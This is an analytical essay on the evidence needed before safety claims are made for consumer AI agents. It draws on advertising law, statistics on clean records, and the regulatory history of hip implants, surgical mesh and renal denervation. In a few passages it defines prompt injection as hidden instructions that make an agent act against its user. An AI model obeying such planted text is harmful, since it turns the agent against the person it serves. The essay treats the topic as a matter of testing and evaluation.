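# What evidence should be required before safety claims are made for consumer AI agents

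## Safety claims and the evidence that can support them

A consumer AI agent is an AI system sold to the public that takes actions for its user, in software or through a machine. For example, an agent can send an email that an ordinary chatbot would only draft. Companies sell agents that shop, book travel and fill in forms, and they are starting to sell robots that do housework. They describe many of these products as safe. A safety claim is any statement, express or implied, that a product will not cause harm or causes less harm than something else. How much evidence a company should have before making such a claim is partly a legal question and partly a statistical one. Older industries, especially medical devices, have already had to answer it.

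Definitions of "agent" vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used products. To be included, a product had to work with little human oversight, break a broad goal into steps, change something outside the conversation, and handle loosely worded or unfamiliar tasks. ChatGPT agent is an everyday software example. In July 2025, OpenAI told users they could use it to "effortlessly plan and book travel itineraries", as quoted in the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) against the company.

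An embodied agent acts through a physical machine, such as a car or a home robot like 1X's NEO. *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026) describes NEO's tendon-driven hands, which sense touch and control their force, and concludes that the robot still needs reliable autonomy to handle everyday chores.

In both cases, the user no longer has to act on the system's output for it to have an effect. Staufer and colleagues point out that chatbots often do harm when a person acts on their output, while agents can do harm directly.

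### What the seller claims, and who says it

An absolute claim, such as "safe for children", is the hardest to support because no amount of testing can prove it and one serious injury refutes it. This may be why companies tend to stop just short of making such claims. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) promises "notifications to keep teens safe". The company also posted on LinkedIn that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", and the Florida Attorney General's Office now cites that sentence as a fraudulent misrepresentation. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising in the United States, warn in the *Health Products Compliance Guidance* that "may" and "helps" do not adequately qualify a claim. The guidance was written for health products and lacks the force of law, but it interprets rules that cover all advertising.

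Comparative claims, such as "safer than a human driver", need two rates, one for the product and one for whatever it replaces. Both rates must come from similar conditions and use the same definition of harm. Buyers may also infer more than the seller stated. FTC staff give the example of an herbal remedy advertised as free of "the side effects of over-the-counter pain relievers". Consumers would probably take this to mean that the remedy has no significant side effects, so the seller would have to support that reading too.

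A safety claim is easier to check when it gives a measured rate. A company might report that its browser agent resisted 99% of attempts at prompt injection, which are instructions hidden in content the agent reads and meant to make it act against its user. The value of that figure depends on which attacks were tested. Weak or well-known attacks will make the agent look safer than it is, even if the tester is honest.

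Companies also claim compliance with standards. Staufer and colleagues found that only five of the 30 agents they studied had no documented compliance standard. The standards they list include SOC 2 and ISO 27001, which mostly concern how a company secures its systems and data, so a firm can meet both and still sell an agent that orders the wrong medicine. Evidence about the agents themselves was much scarcer. At the end of 2025, only four of the 30 had an agent-specific system card (a developer's technical report on a system's abilities and risks), and 25 disclosed no internal safety results.

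A product's name can also carry a claim. FTC staff give the invented names "Cold Away" and "Arthricure" as examples. "Arthricure" implies that the product cures arthritis, regardless of the small print. The test is the net impression on a reasonable consumer, not the seller's intent. By the same reasoning, a name like "Guardian" for a home robot would carry a safety claim by itself.

Safety claims usually appear in advertising, which FTC staff define to include press releases, interviews, trade shows and social media. A technical report written for specialists fits that definition less clearly, but once a company quotes the report's best figure in a press release, that figure is plainly advertising.

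Agents can now make safety claims too. If a user asks an agent whether a website is safe to pay on, no one at the company will have reviewed the answer. Florida has taken a step toward treating a product's speech as the seller's. Its Attorney General's Office alleges that ChatGPT's first-person pronouns and emotive language falsely represent it as having human characteristics. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October 2026. According to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), Iowa accuses the chatbot of pretending to be compassionate while preying on the vulnerable. OpenAI replied that the teen version has safeguards designed to reduce exposure to self-harm, violence and explicit content. Evidence that OpenAI designed the safeguards for that purpose would not show that teenagers are safe.

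### Kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to produce is usually a comparison with an older product. If the new product resembles one already on sale with a tolerable safety record, the seller argues that the new one will do no worse. This argument doesn't account for risks in the old product that nobody has discovered.

A bench test puts a machine or component through fixed conditions in a laboratory. It lets engineers measure how hard a robot's fingers squeeze and how reliably they stop, more precisely than would be possible in any home, but it doesn't show whether the robot will try to pick up a wine glass.

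The rough equivalent for software is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In an adversarial test, people or programs try to make the system fail. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of attacks that make an agent do what the attacker wants. Both kinds of test are fast and repeatable, but developers often run them on the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues stress that an agent's safety also depends on its planning, tools and memory. A good score for the model is therefore weak evidence that the product is safe.

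A controlled trial compares people who are given the product with similar people who are not, ideally with people assigned to the two groups at random. It is the best way to learn whether the product caused a change, because the comparison group shows what would have happened without it. The trial supports claims only about the conditions it tested. FTC staff give the example of a weight-loss supplement that beat a placebo by a real margin in a study where both groups also dieted and exercised. An advertisement that leaves out the diet and exercise is misleading, even though the trial was sound.

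Field data are records of harm and use collected after a product is on sale. They come from real homes and users, including careless ones, and may be the only practical source of evidence on rare harms. However, they become available only after people have been exposed to the risk. Injury counts also have to be compared with the number of products in use, because forty reported injuries among a thousand robots is a far higher rate than forty among a million.

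A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Although it adds no new data, it requires the company to explain how each test affects the conclusion, so critics can find any weak steps.

Outside certification means that someone other than the seller checks the product or the evidence. Its value depends on what the certifier examined and who paid. In its policy statement on advertising substantiation, the FTC (1984) declined to treat approval by an industry's self-regulation group as automatic protection from prosecution. Staufer and colleagues could document third-party testing for three of the 30 agents in the index.

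### When the proof is due

Law can demand evidence at different moments, and the moment largely decides who bears the risk of ignorance.

Some products need proof before sale. According to the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Overview of Device Regulation*, the maker of a medical device that requires clearance may not distribute it until the FDA has sent a letter authorizing it to do so. While evidence is lacking, the maker loses time and money, and patients may go without a useful device.

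The FTC does not approve claims in advance, but advertising law requires a seller to have evidence for a claim, known as substantiation, by the time it makes the claim publicly. A company that makes no safety claims avoids most of this duty, but FTC staff say it may still have to disclose significant risks.

Product liability applies after harm has occurred, so injured people bear the risk until a court shifts it to the company. The Florida Attorney General's Office argues that ChatGPT is defective because it "failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect", and separately that OpenAI failed to warn of known dangers.

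Medical device regulation is the most developed system of proof before sale, and AI products already go through it. US law sorts devices into three classes by risk. *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (Sarata, 2023) gives the examples of an elastic bandage for Class I (low risk), a stethoscope for Class II (moderate) and a silicone breast implant for Class III (high). Most Class I devices need no review before sale. Most Class II devices need 510(k) clearance, for which the maker must show that the device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, an older device already lawfully on sale. Most Class III devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must show safety and effectiveness directly, with clinical data. The law automatically puts any new type of device in Class III, however low its risk. Through a third route, De Novo, the FDA can move a new device of low or moderate risk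 down to Class I or II, and that device can then serve as a predicate for later ones. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them through 510(k).

### How much a clean record proves

Sellers often report that nothing has gone wrong so far. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues wrote *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) in response to surgeons who similarly claimed zero deaths, or even zero complications, in their operations. They recommended a formula now known as the rule of three: if no harm occurs in n trials, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

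The derivation is short. Let p be the chance of harm in a single trial. The chance that one trial passes without harm is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent trials all do is (1 − p)^n. Now look for the largest p that a clean record leaves plausible, taking "plausible" to mean that the record had at least a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

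Suppose a shopping agent makes 300 test purchases without a mistake. The 95% upper bound on its error rate is then about 3/300, or 1% (the exact figure is 0.99%). An error rate of 1% would be poor for this kind of product, because a household that let the agent make five purchases a week could expect two or three bad ones a year. The test does not rule that out. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the company needs 30,000 purchases without a mistake, and to lower it to one in a million, it needs three million. A single failure among the original 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

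The formula also sets a minimum number of trials for comparative claims. If careful people make one bad purchase in a thousand, an agent needs at least 3,000 trials without a bad purchase before its maker can say with 95% confidence that it does better.

Even at 95% confidence, a good test result can be due to luck. If twenty companies each sold an agent with a true error rate of 1%, and each ran 300 trials, on average one of them would see no errors and would probably advertise that result.

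O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, lists the assumptions behind all of this: independent events, only two possible outcomes and a constant probability. AI agents fit none of them well. Three hundred purchases of the same item from the same shop are closer to one trial than to 300, because whatever let the agent succeed the first time will probably let it succeed again. Someone must also be able to tell harm from no harm at the end of each trial, which is easy for a broken glass and hard for a teenager's slowly growing dependence on a chatbot. The probability changes whenever the company updates the model. The Congressional Research Service notes the same difficulty in device law, where the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged.

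The trials must also resemble real use. Deliberate attacks distort the estimates most, because an attacker who finds a hidden instruction that works will use it repeatedly. A failure rate estimated from ordinary browsing is then a poor guide to the risk users face.

### Feasible and credible

Two tests apply to the standard of proof in each case below. The standard is feasible if a company can afford to gather the evidence and can do so in time to matter. It is credible if the evidence would have exposed the harm that occurred.

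Advertising law already takes feasibility into account. When the FTC decides how much support a claim needs, it weighs the cost of developing the evidence, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, and what experts in the field think reasonable. That cost differs enormously between products. A software company can run a thousand copies of its agent at once and finish 30,000 test errands quickly. Ten home robots, each doing one chore an hour around the clock, would need 125 days to complete 30,000 chores, and a major software update partway through would weaken the earlier results as evidence about the updated robots.

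Evidence that is easy to gather can fail the credibility test completely. If the company runs all 30,000 software errands on mock websites it built, none of them will expose the agent to prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden by a stranger. Staufer and colleagues found that documented security incidents with browser agents are concentrated in prompt injection.

A fair objection to judging evidence by the harm that came later is that, with hindsight, one can always describe a test that would have caught the problem. A kind of evidence therefore passes the credibility test only if the version a competent person would have specified before the product went on sale would have shown the harm. If a product is too new to have a record, the test has to use the nearest documented harm from a similar product, which makes the verdict on home robots less certain than the verdict on hip implants.

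## Hip implants and surgical mesh cleared by comparison with older products

The FDA cleared an artificial hip and several surgical meshes through its 510(k) process, based on a comparison with older devices. These products then injured patients, and the surviving records are detailed enough to identify the flaw in the argument from comparison.

### The steps of a 510(k) application

The maker first chooses a predicate, which can be any device lawfully on sale before 28 May 1976, when the Medical Device Amendments became law, or any device the FDA has cleared since. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) points out that even a device its maker has voluntarily recalled is eligible, unless the FDA formally removed it from the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded. Jeffrey Shuren, who then ran the FDA's device center, said in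 2012 that the law required the agency to accept such predicates, according to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013).

The maker then shows that the new device has the same intended use as the predicate, such as replacing a worn hip joint. But Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) report in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* that "intended use" has no clear official definition and that FDA reviewers apply the term inconsistently.

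Next, if the new device differs in design, material or energy source, the maker must show that the differences raise no new kind of safety question and that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. For example, a longer bone screw made of the same steel raises the familiar question of whether it will snap, while a screw that dissolves in the body raises a new question about what its residue does.

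The supporting data usually come from bench tests that measure things like how much force a part withstands or how fast it wears. Clinical data are rare. Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite a study by Liebeskind and colleagues that traced surgical robots back through the chains of older products used as comparisons for clearance. Of the clearances in those chains, 7.3% included clinical data and 27.9% had no supporting data.

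Clearance therefore establishes only how a device compares with its predicate. If one in ten patients with the predicate needs a second operation, a new device with the same failure rate is equivalent to it. FDA clearance letters refer makers to a regulation titled "Misbranding by reference to premarket notification", which forbids companies from suggesting that clearance is official approval. A company that advertises a device as safe because the FDA cleared it overstates the FDA's finding.

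Congress allowed the riskiest devices, Class III, to use 510(k) clearance only temporarily, and only if they were of a type already on sale in 1976. The FDA was supposed to either lower each type's class or require premarket approval, and in 1990 Congress told it to set a schedule for doing so. Ardaugh and colleagues found that in December 2012 makers could still bring 19 types of Class III device, including metal-on-metal hips, to market through 510(k) clearance.

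### One hip, two reviews

An artificial hip replaces the ball at the top of the thigh bone and the socket it turns in. Conventional implants have a metal ball and a plastic cup. The plastic slowly wears away, so younger and more active patients often need another operation. According to *Out of joint* (Cohen, 2011), surgeons wanted both parts made of metal because, under ideal conditions, a film of fluid keeps the polished surfaces apart and they hardly wear.

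DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, launched its metal-on-metal hip, the ASR (articular surface replacement), in Europe in 2003 to compete with the popular Birmingham hip. It sold two versions with the same metal cup. The resurfacing version preserved more of the thigh bone, while the total-hip version, the ASR XL, replaced the top of the bone with a ball on a stem.

In the United States the two versions had to meet different standards. Resurfacing was a new procedure, so the FDA required premarket approval and a clinical trial. In the trial, 4.9% of the ASR patients fractured a thigh bone within two years. Cohen writes that surgeons experienced in resurfacing should see these fractures in no more than 1% of patients a year. Only about a quarter of the trial's patients were women, who tended to do worse with the implant, so the results would probably have been worse if more women had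 taken part.

The FDA turned the application down in August 2009. Meier obtained the letter, in which the agency called the metal levels in some patients' blood "concerning" and wrote that the hip was performing somewhat worse abroad than DePuy's own data indicated (*Hip Device Phaseout Followed F.D.A. Data Request*, 2012). In *Our Response to the New York Times Regarding the ASR® Hip System* (Johnson & Johnson, 2012), a letter to employees, DePuy's president, Andrew Ekdahl, denied that the FDA had concluded there was a safety problem. He wrote that the agency had asked for significant additional data while demand for resurfacing was falling, and that withdrawing the application was "purely a business decision."

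By then Americans had been receiving the total-hip version for four years. The FDA had cleared it on 5 August 2005. DePuy Orthopaedics' *510(k) Summary* (2005) lists three predicates: the cup liners of DePuy's Pinnacle hip, a metal hip made by Wright Medical, and the heads and sleeves of DePuy's Ultima. Its case for equivalence is one sentence citing similarities in design, material and intended use, and it reports no test results. FDA officials said in Meier's *The Implants Loophole* (2010) that DePuy had also cited clinical data from the Ultima, whose cup had a completely different design.

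Ardaugh and colleagues traced the chain of comparisons behind the ASR XL, starting from some larger sizes that the FDA cleared in July 2008. They found 95 devices across more than five decades, including 52 different cups. The chain went back to three metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Makers had discontinued all three long before the ASR existed because patients with them needed repeat surgery much more often than patients with other hips.

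The comparison had a second weakness, which Ardaugh and colleagues call a split predicate. As RAPS summarizes it, the ASR XL's surface, its metal-on-metal joint and its large head each had a precedent, but no earlier device had combined them. A company could make the same mistake with a software agent by pointing to a safe browser, a safe payment system and a well-tested language model without having tested how the model uses the browser and payment system.

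### The cup

The cup was unusually shallow, and this untested difference caused the harm. When the ball of a metal hip presses on the rim of the cup instead of its inner surface, which engineers call edge loading, the fluid film fails and metal scrapes metal. *Effect of femoral head size on the wear of metal on metal* explains that a cup that covers less of the ball gives the joint a wider range of motion, but is more likely to wear at its edge if the surgeon sets it at a slightly wrong angle. In ASR patients, metal debris destroyed muscle and bone around the joint, and cobalt and chromium entered the blood.

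DePuy blamed the surgeons. Cohen quotes an internal email attributing one surgeon's complications entirely to his technique, although he was experienced in resurfacing. A badly angled cup does wear faster, but Stephen Graves, director of Australia's joint registry, said that surgeons who did many of these operations had the same failure rates as those who did few. In 2007 a DePuy engineer presented two-year results from operations by the surgeons who had designed the ASR. Even among their patients, 30% of women and 7.5% of men had markedly raised metal levels in their blood.

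Surgical technique is an even less plausible explanation for the gap between the ASR and other resurfacing implants. *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty* (Yuen, Pang and colleagues, 2023) cites Australian figures showing that surgeons had to replace 10.9% of ASR resurfacing implants within five years, compared with 4% of all other resurfacing implants. Any of those other implants would have looked similar to the ASR on paper.

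The FDA recorded the cause of the recall as "Device Design" in its *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011). DePuy has never accepted that the hip was defective. Even by the company's account, the cup tolerated less surgical error than its competitors' cups did, which matters because patients cannot ensure that their operation is perfect. A seller of home robots who blames careless users is in a similar position if the earlier product tolerated the same carelessness.

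DePuy could have identified the right test at the time. In 2005, the year of the US clearance, Derek McMinn, who designed the Birmingham hip, criticized the shallow cup and its inner rim at a public debate in Helsinki and predicted greater wear. He was a competitor, so DePuy had some reason to discount him, but it could have tested his prediction cheaply by running the cup on a simulator at the bad angles that ordinary surgery produces.

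DePuy did run simulator tests, and it used them to sell the hip. Sales representatives showed surgeons pictures of an ASR in clear fluid beside a Birmingham hip in fluid black with metal. The pictures persuaded at least one high-volume surgeon, Tony Nargol, to switch. Cohen found from the accompanying journal article that the ASR's fluid had been changed and that the two pictures came from different points in the test. DePuy declined to respond to what it called speculation.

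### How registries found the failures

A joint registry records every implant operation in a country and links it to any later surgery on the same joint. If surgeons have to remove or replace part of an implant, the registry counts a revision. It also counts the implants that are still working, so it can calculate a failure rate. Graves defends revision as a measure by arguing that nobody can dispute whether it happened.

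About 1% of hip implants are usually expected to need revision each year. In 2007 the Australian registry reported that the revision rate for DePuy's ASR hip had reached 5.16% after two years (95% confidence interval 3.50% to 7.56%). Between then and 2009 the registry warned DePuy and the Australian regulator 17 times, according to a presentation by Graves. In its 2009 report, the registry for England and Wales put the revision rate for the resurfacing version at 7.5% after three years, according to *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* (Wienroth, McCormack and Joyce, 2014). The next year it put the rate for the ASR XL at about 13% after five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements.

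DePuy recalled both versions worldwide in August 2010. About 93,000 patients had received one, roughly a third of them in the United States. Later results were worse. *The 10-year outcomes of the ASR XL Acetabular System* reports that 24.3% of the total hip replacements at one Chinese hospital needed early revision. Johnson & Johnson offered around 8,000 American patients a settlement in 2013, which Wienroth and colleagues put at an estimated $2.47 billion.

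The registries detected the problem, but DePuy was free to dispute their data. It circulated a paper by one of the ASR's designers arguing that Australian surgeons were still learning the procedure, and its marketing staff quibbled over the definition of a revision. Meier's documents show that executives began phasing out the hip in September 2009, weeks after the FDA's refusal, while continuing to sell the remaining stock. The company attributed the phase-out to slow sales. Surgeons kept implanting ASR hips throughout the three years between the first Australian report and the global recall.

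American doctors had even less evidence, because the country had no national joint registry and relied largely on reports of individual problems. Pane, Verhamme and colleagues (2020), in *Descriptive analysis of postmarket surveillance data for hip implants*, examined ten years of such reports to the FDA about a different type of hip. All 2,377 had come through manufacturers, and 45% listed the device problem as unknown. Without sales figures, nobody could calculate a rate from the reports. In May 2011, nine months after the ASR was recalled, the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to run follow-up studies, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012).

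### Whether a trial would have been practical

The British device regulator told Cohen that clinical studies before sale may be too small and too short to detect problems with implants. For the ASR this can be checked with a standard formula for the number of patients needed in each of two groups:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates of the new and the old implant, 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. After two years, the ASR's failure rate was about 5%, against an expected 2%. With those rates, the formula gives roughly 585 patients per group. After five years, the failure rate was about 13% against 3%, and 112 patients per group would have been enough.

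A trial with about 1,200 patients would probably have revealed the ASR's problems in two years, and one with fewer than 250 would probably have done so in five, plus the time needed to enroll patients. Such trials are demanding, but 93,000 people received the implant. DePuy had to run a trial of the resurfacing version anyway, and that trial showed a raised fracture rate within two years.

Waiting for evidence can harm patients who lack a good alternative, but hip patients had one, because ordinary hip replacements already lasted well. Cohen counts more than 1,539 combinations of stem and cup in the 2010 Australian data, of which surgeons commonly used only 72. The makers' argument that stricter rules deny patients better technology is weak in a crowded market where the existing product works. It would be equally weak for an agent that does a task most people already do safely themselves.

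By the two tests set out earlier, DePuy's comparison was feasible but not credible, because it could not have revealed the problem with the cup. A two-year trial would have been credible and, though expensive, feasible. A simulator test at steep angles might have been both, although a simulator cannot reproduce how living tissue reacts to metal.

### Surgical mesh

Surgical mesh is a net of synthetic or animal material that surgeons use to reinforce weak tissue, most often in hernias. Some surgeons also used it for pelvic organ prolapse, in which organs such as the bladder drop and press into the vagina. Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, traced all 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015 back through generations of predicates, the older products used for comparison.

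The study found 400 distinct ancestors of the new meshes. Of these, 97% descended from six meshes sold before 1976, when makers did not have to show that a device was safe. One of the six, Ethicon's Mersilene, had 183 descendants, and another, Prolene, had 120. A typical new mesh cited one predicate but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations.

The evidence did not grow with each new generation of mesh. Zargar and Carr checked the public records of the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each and found no clinical data. Two of the meshes predated the 1976 law, six had no summary in the FDA's database, and the summaries for the other three mentioned bench tests without giving details.

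Three of the 400 ancestors had been recalled for design or material flaws that caused serious harm. They had been on sale for three to five years before their recalls, long enough to become predicates for newer products. Of the 74 new meshes with a traceable ancestry, 12 descended from at least one of the three, and five from all three. A typical mesh cites a predicate that reached the market about four and a half years earlier, so a maker following normal practice compares its product with one whose faults, if it has any, may be about to become known.

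A mesh whose chain of predicates includes a recalled device doesn't necessarily share that device's flaw, and Zargar and Carr acknowledge that they could not measure how often meshes do. Boston Scientific, for example, sold the ProteGen sling to support the urethra in women with incontinence and recalled it in 1999, after it had eroded through patients' tissue. Ethicon had already used ProteGen as a predicate for its own sling, the TVT, which the FDA cleared in 1998 and which then served as a predicate for others. The recall left the TVT's clearance intact, and the TVT went on to do far better than ProteGen, including in randomized trials. Neither ProteGen's clearance nor its recall showed whether the TVT was safe.

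In 2002, the FDA cleared the first surgical mesh specifically for repairing prolapse through the vagina, as a moderate-risk device. Reports of pain and of mesh eroding into nearby organs rose over the following years. In January 2012, the agency ordered makers to study the effects on patients, and most stopped selling their products instead. The FDA proposed moving the mesh to Class III in 2014 and did so in January 2016, which required the remaining makers to apply for premarket approval. In April 2019, it ordered the last two, Boston Scientific and Coloplast, to stop selling the mesh because they had not shown a reasonable assurance that it was safe and effective.

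Sales of the mesh ended seventeen years after the first clearance because the FDA changed the standard of proof. The product itself had changed little. The FDA had originally asked whether it resembled an older mesh. When the agency later asked for evidence that the mesh was safe and worked, the makers could not provide it.

### Predicate drift

Small changes can add up over a long chain of comparisons until the newest device has little in common with the first. Lefkovich and Rothenberg call this predicate creep. They tested a method for detecting it on the da Vinci Si, a robot that holds and moves instruments while a surgeon controls them from a console. Its ancestry contained 50 devices in 15 of the FDA's product categories, including a gauze dissector, a syringe for inflating balloons and a positioning system classed with operating tables.

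None of this means the robot is unsafe. Lefkovich and Rothenberg think that additional testing probably supported the original da Vinci's application, and that bench testing usually deals with small amounts of drift. They worry that a maker can combine several well-understood devices into a new type of device while each comparison in the chain looks reasonable by itself.

Drift can also make a product less safe even if every version passes its comparison with the one before. Suppose the tests are too coarse to detect an increase of 10% or less in the failure rate between versions. After seven generations, about the average for the meshes, the rate could be up to 1.1⁷ times the original, or 1.95 times, which is nearly double. Most changes would presumably be neutral or improvements, so the actual increase would probably be smaller. But a maker who compares only neighboring versions cannot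 tell whether undetected increases have accumulated.

A software agent could go through seven versions in a year, whereas seven generations of mesh took decades. If each version is compared only with the one before it, small losses in safety can add up unnoticed. Comparing each version with a fixed reference as well removes most of this problem. The reference must have a known failure rate, and the company must keep it running long enough to test new versions against it.

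### What recall rates can and cannot settle

The strongest evidence for the 510(k) route is that most devices cleared through it stay on the market. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k)* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) matched all 48,376 devices cleared from 2008 to 2023 against the FDA's recall records. The FDA listed recalls for 5,355 of them, or 11.1%, over a median follow-up of 9.6 years. The rate for surgical mesh and related tissue products was 10.8%.

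That last figure is a reason for caution about using recalls to measure safety. A torn package can lead to a recall. Dhawan and colleagues list the recall of a laser whose console label lacked a required danger symbol. It affected two units and was Class II, the middle grade of severity, as was the ASR recall. Essure, an implanted device that Bayer withdrew after serious safety concerns, was never recalled.

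Comparing recall rates between the two main routes doesn't help much either. Dhawan and colleagues cite a study by Dubin and colleagues of 28,556 devices, in which those with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall risk of those with 510(k) clearance, probably because the FDA reserves premarket approval for riskier devices. In *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices Are Dependent on the FDA*, Pellerin, Adamson and Janney (2020) found that 89% of recalled knee implants had come through 510(k) clearance, compared with 86% of all orthopedic devices. They concluded that the difference was too small to blame the route for the recalls.

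Comparing devices within the 510(k) route avoids some of this trouble, and two 2023 studies in the medical journal *JAMA* did this. According to a summary by Dhawan and colleagues, Everhart and colleagues found that predicates had become older over time and that more of them had ongoing recalls, while Kadakia and colleagues found that devices citing recalled predicates were more likely to be recalled later. The second result is consistent with devices inheriting flaws from their predicates, but it could also occur because some kinds of device are riskier than others, and a device and its predicate would both be of the riskier kind.

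The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, had already made the more basic criticism in 2011. It judged that substantial equivalence could not guarantee safety and recommended replacing the 510(k) process, but the FDA kept it. This objection doesn't depend on how many cleared devices fail, because comparing a device with an untested predicate gives no reason to believe the device is safe.

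Defenders of clearance by comparison have a fair point that the evidence required should be proportionate to the risk. Makers change devices constantly, often to fix a fault, and a trial for every new screw length would delay the fixes and use up patients and money that could go to testing riskier products. In UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), even Rita Redberg, who co-wrote the ASR ancestry study, calls for randomized trials only for high-risk devices.

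Deciding what counts as a small change is difficult. In 2008 DePuy asked to add larger sizes of the ASR XL, this time naming the original ASR among the predicates. In the application, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEPUY ASR XL MODULAR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM (K080991)*, DePuy described the change as simply the addition of cup sizes and reported no clinical data. The Australian registry had flagged the ASR the year before. Researchers later found that metal-on-metal total hips failed 2% more often for each extra millimeter of head size, as RAPS reported.

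### When comparison is enough

Lefkovich and Rothenberg report that most academics accept a direct comparison with one existing device as significant assurance in most cases. The hip and mesh records suggest that the existing device must have a measured rate of harm, based on enough users over enough time, and that this rate must be acceptable. Being on sale is not a substitute for that evidence, because the ASR was on sale, and so were the three earliest hips in its chain of comparisons.

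The maker also has to know how the older product causes harm and show that the change doesn't affect that mechanism. A new color for a robot's casing wouldn't affect it, but a new gripper would, as would a new language model in a shopping agent, even if the screens look similar. When a change does affect the mechanism, the maker has to test the changed part directly in the conditions most likely to make it fail, which for the ASR hip implant meant a cup set at a bad angle. The maker can still rely on comparison for the rest of the product.

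Some harms take longer to appear than any test before sale can last, and these call for a registry. The Australian registry needed only a list of who had received which implant and a clear event to count. A maker of home robots could record who owns which robot from the first delivery. Counting injuries is harder. A household may not report a scalded hand or a broken toe, so the maker would have to ask every owner at fixed intervals instead of waiting for complaints. The results should also go to someone with the power to stop sales, since DePuy had three years of Australian data and kept selling its implant.

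## Renal denervation and the requirement for a controlled trial

The resurfacing version of DePuy's hip needed premarket approval, and the trial required for it revealed a problem early. Renal denervation, a treatment for high blood pressure, also needed premarket approval in the United States, where a controlled trial overturned results that doctors in dozens of other countries were already relying on.

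### How US law came to require trials

Around 1960, thousands of women, most of them in Europe, gave birth to babies with severe limb defects after taking the sedative thalidomide during pregnancy. The US Congress responded in 1962 by requiring drug makers to show in well-controlled studies that a new drug worked. They already had to show that it was safe.

The 1976 device law was looser. For premarket approval, a maker must give the FDA "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness using valid scientific evidence. Under a 1978 section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) that is still in force, the FDA can accept well-controlled investigations, but also studies without matched controls, well-documented case histories and reports of significant experience with a device already on sale. The FDA can't treat isolated case reports or unsupported opinions as proof of safety, though it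 may use them to identify devices that need a closer look.

The rules require different evidence for safety and effectiveness. Evidence that a device works must come mainly from well-controlled investigations of a standardized version, unless the FDA decides that other evidence is enough. For safety, the agency may ask for animal, human or laboratory studies. A device counts as safe if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks and it poses no unreasonable risk of injury. A device with no benefit therefore cannot meet the legal definition of safe, even if it rarely hurts anyone.

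### Two promising studies

Nerves around the kidney's arteries carry signals that raise blood pressure. In the 1930s and 1940s surgeons cut such nerves in patients with severe hypertension, which lowered their pressure but often left them faint when they stood up. Renal denervation is a less drastic version in which a doctor threads a catheter from the groin into the renal artery and uses radio-frequency energy to destroy the nerves around it.

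The first study, SYMPLICITY HTN-1, began in June 2007. *Catheter-based renal sympathetic denervation for resistant hypertension* (Krum, Schlaich and colleagues, 2009) reported on 45 treated patients in Australia and Europe. Their blood pressure averaged 177/101 mm Hg, although they took nearly five drugs each. Systolic pressure, the first number, fell by 14 mm Hg after one month and by 27 after a year. The only comparison group was five patients whose arteries were unsuitable for the procedure. Krum and colleagues called for randomized trials.

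In *Renal sympathetic denervation in patients with treatment-resistant hypertension (The Symplicity HTN-2 Trial)*, Esler, Krum and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 52 patients to denervation on top of their existing treatment and 54 to existing treatment alone. After six months, systolic pressure had fallen by 32 mm Hg in the first group and risen by 1 mm Hg in the second. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in 10,000 trials (p < 0.0001). But the patients knew which treatment they had received, and so did the people who analyzed the data. Ardian, which made the catheter, paid for the study.

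Five days after the results appeared online, Medtronic (2010) announced that it would buy Ardian for $800 million plus later payments, and cited the 33 mm Hg difference. The catheter already had the CE mark, which allows sale in Europe. The Lincoln Daily News reported that European regulators asked device makers to prove only safety before sale and left effectiveness to later surveillance. By 2014, doctors in more than 80 countries were performing renal denervation, and thousands of patients had undergone it.

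### The trial with a sham procedure

The FDA wanted a stricter test before it would allow sales. Bhatt, Kandzari and colleagues (2014) describe that test, the Medtronic-funded SYMPLICITY HTN-3 trial, in *A Controlled Trial of Renal Denervation for Resistant Hypertension*. They enrolled 535 patients at 88 American sites between October 2011 and May 2013. Each patient had a systolic pressure of at least 160 mm Hg while taking three or more drugs at the highest doses they could tolerate.

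Doctors inserted a catheter through every patient's groin to take images of the renal arteries. They then performed denervation on 364 patients, chosen at random. The other 171 had only the imaging, which served as the sham procedure. Neither the patients nor the staff who measured their blood pressure knew who had received denervation.

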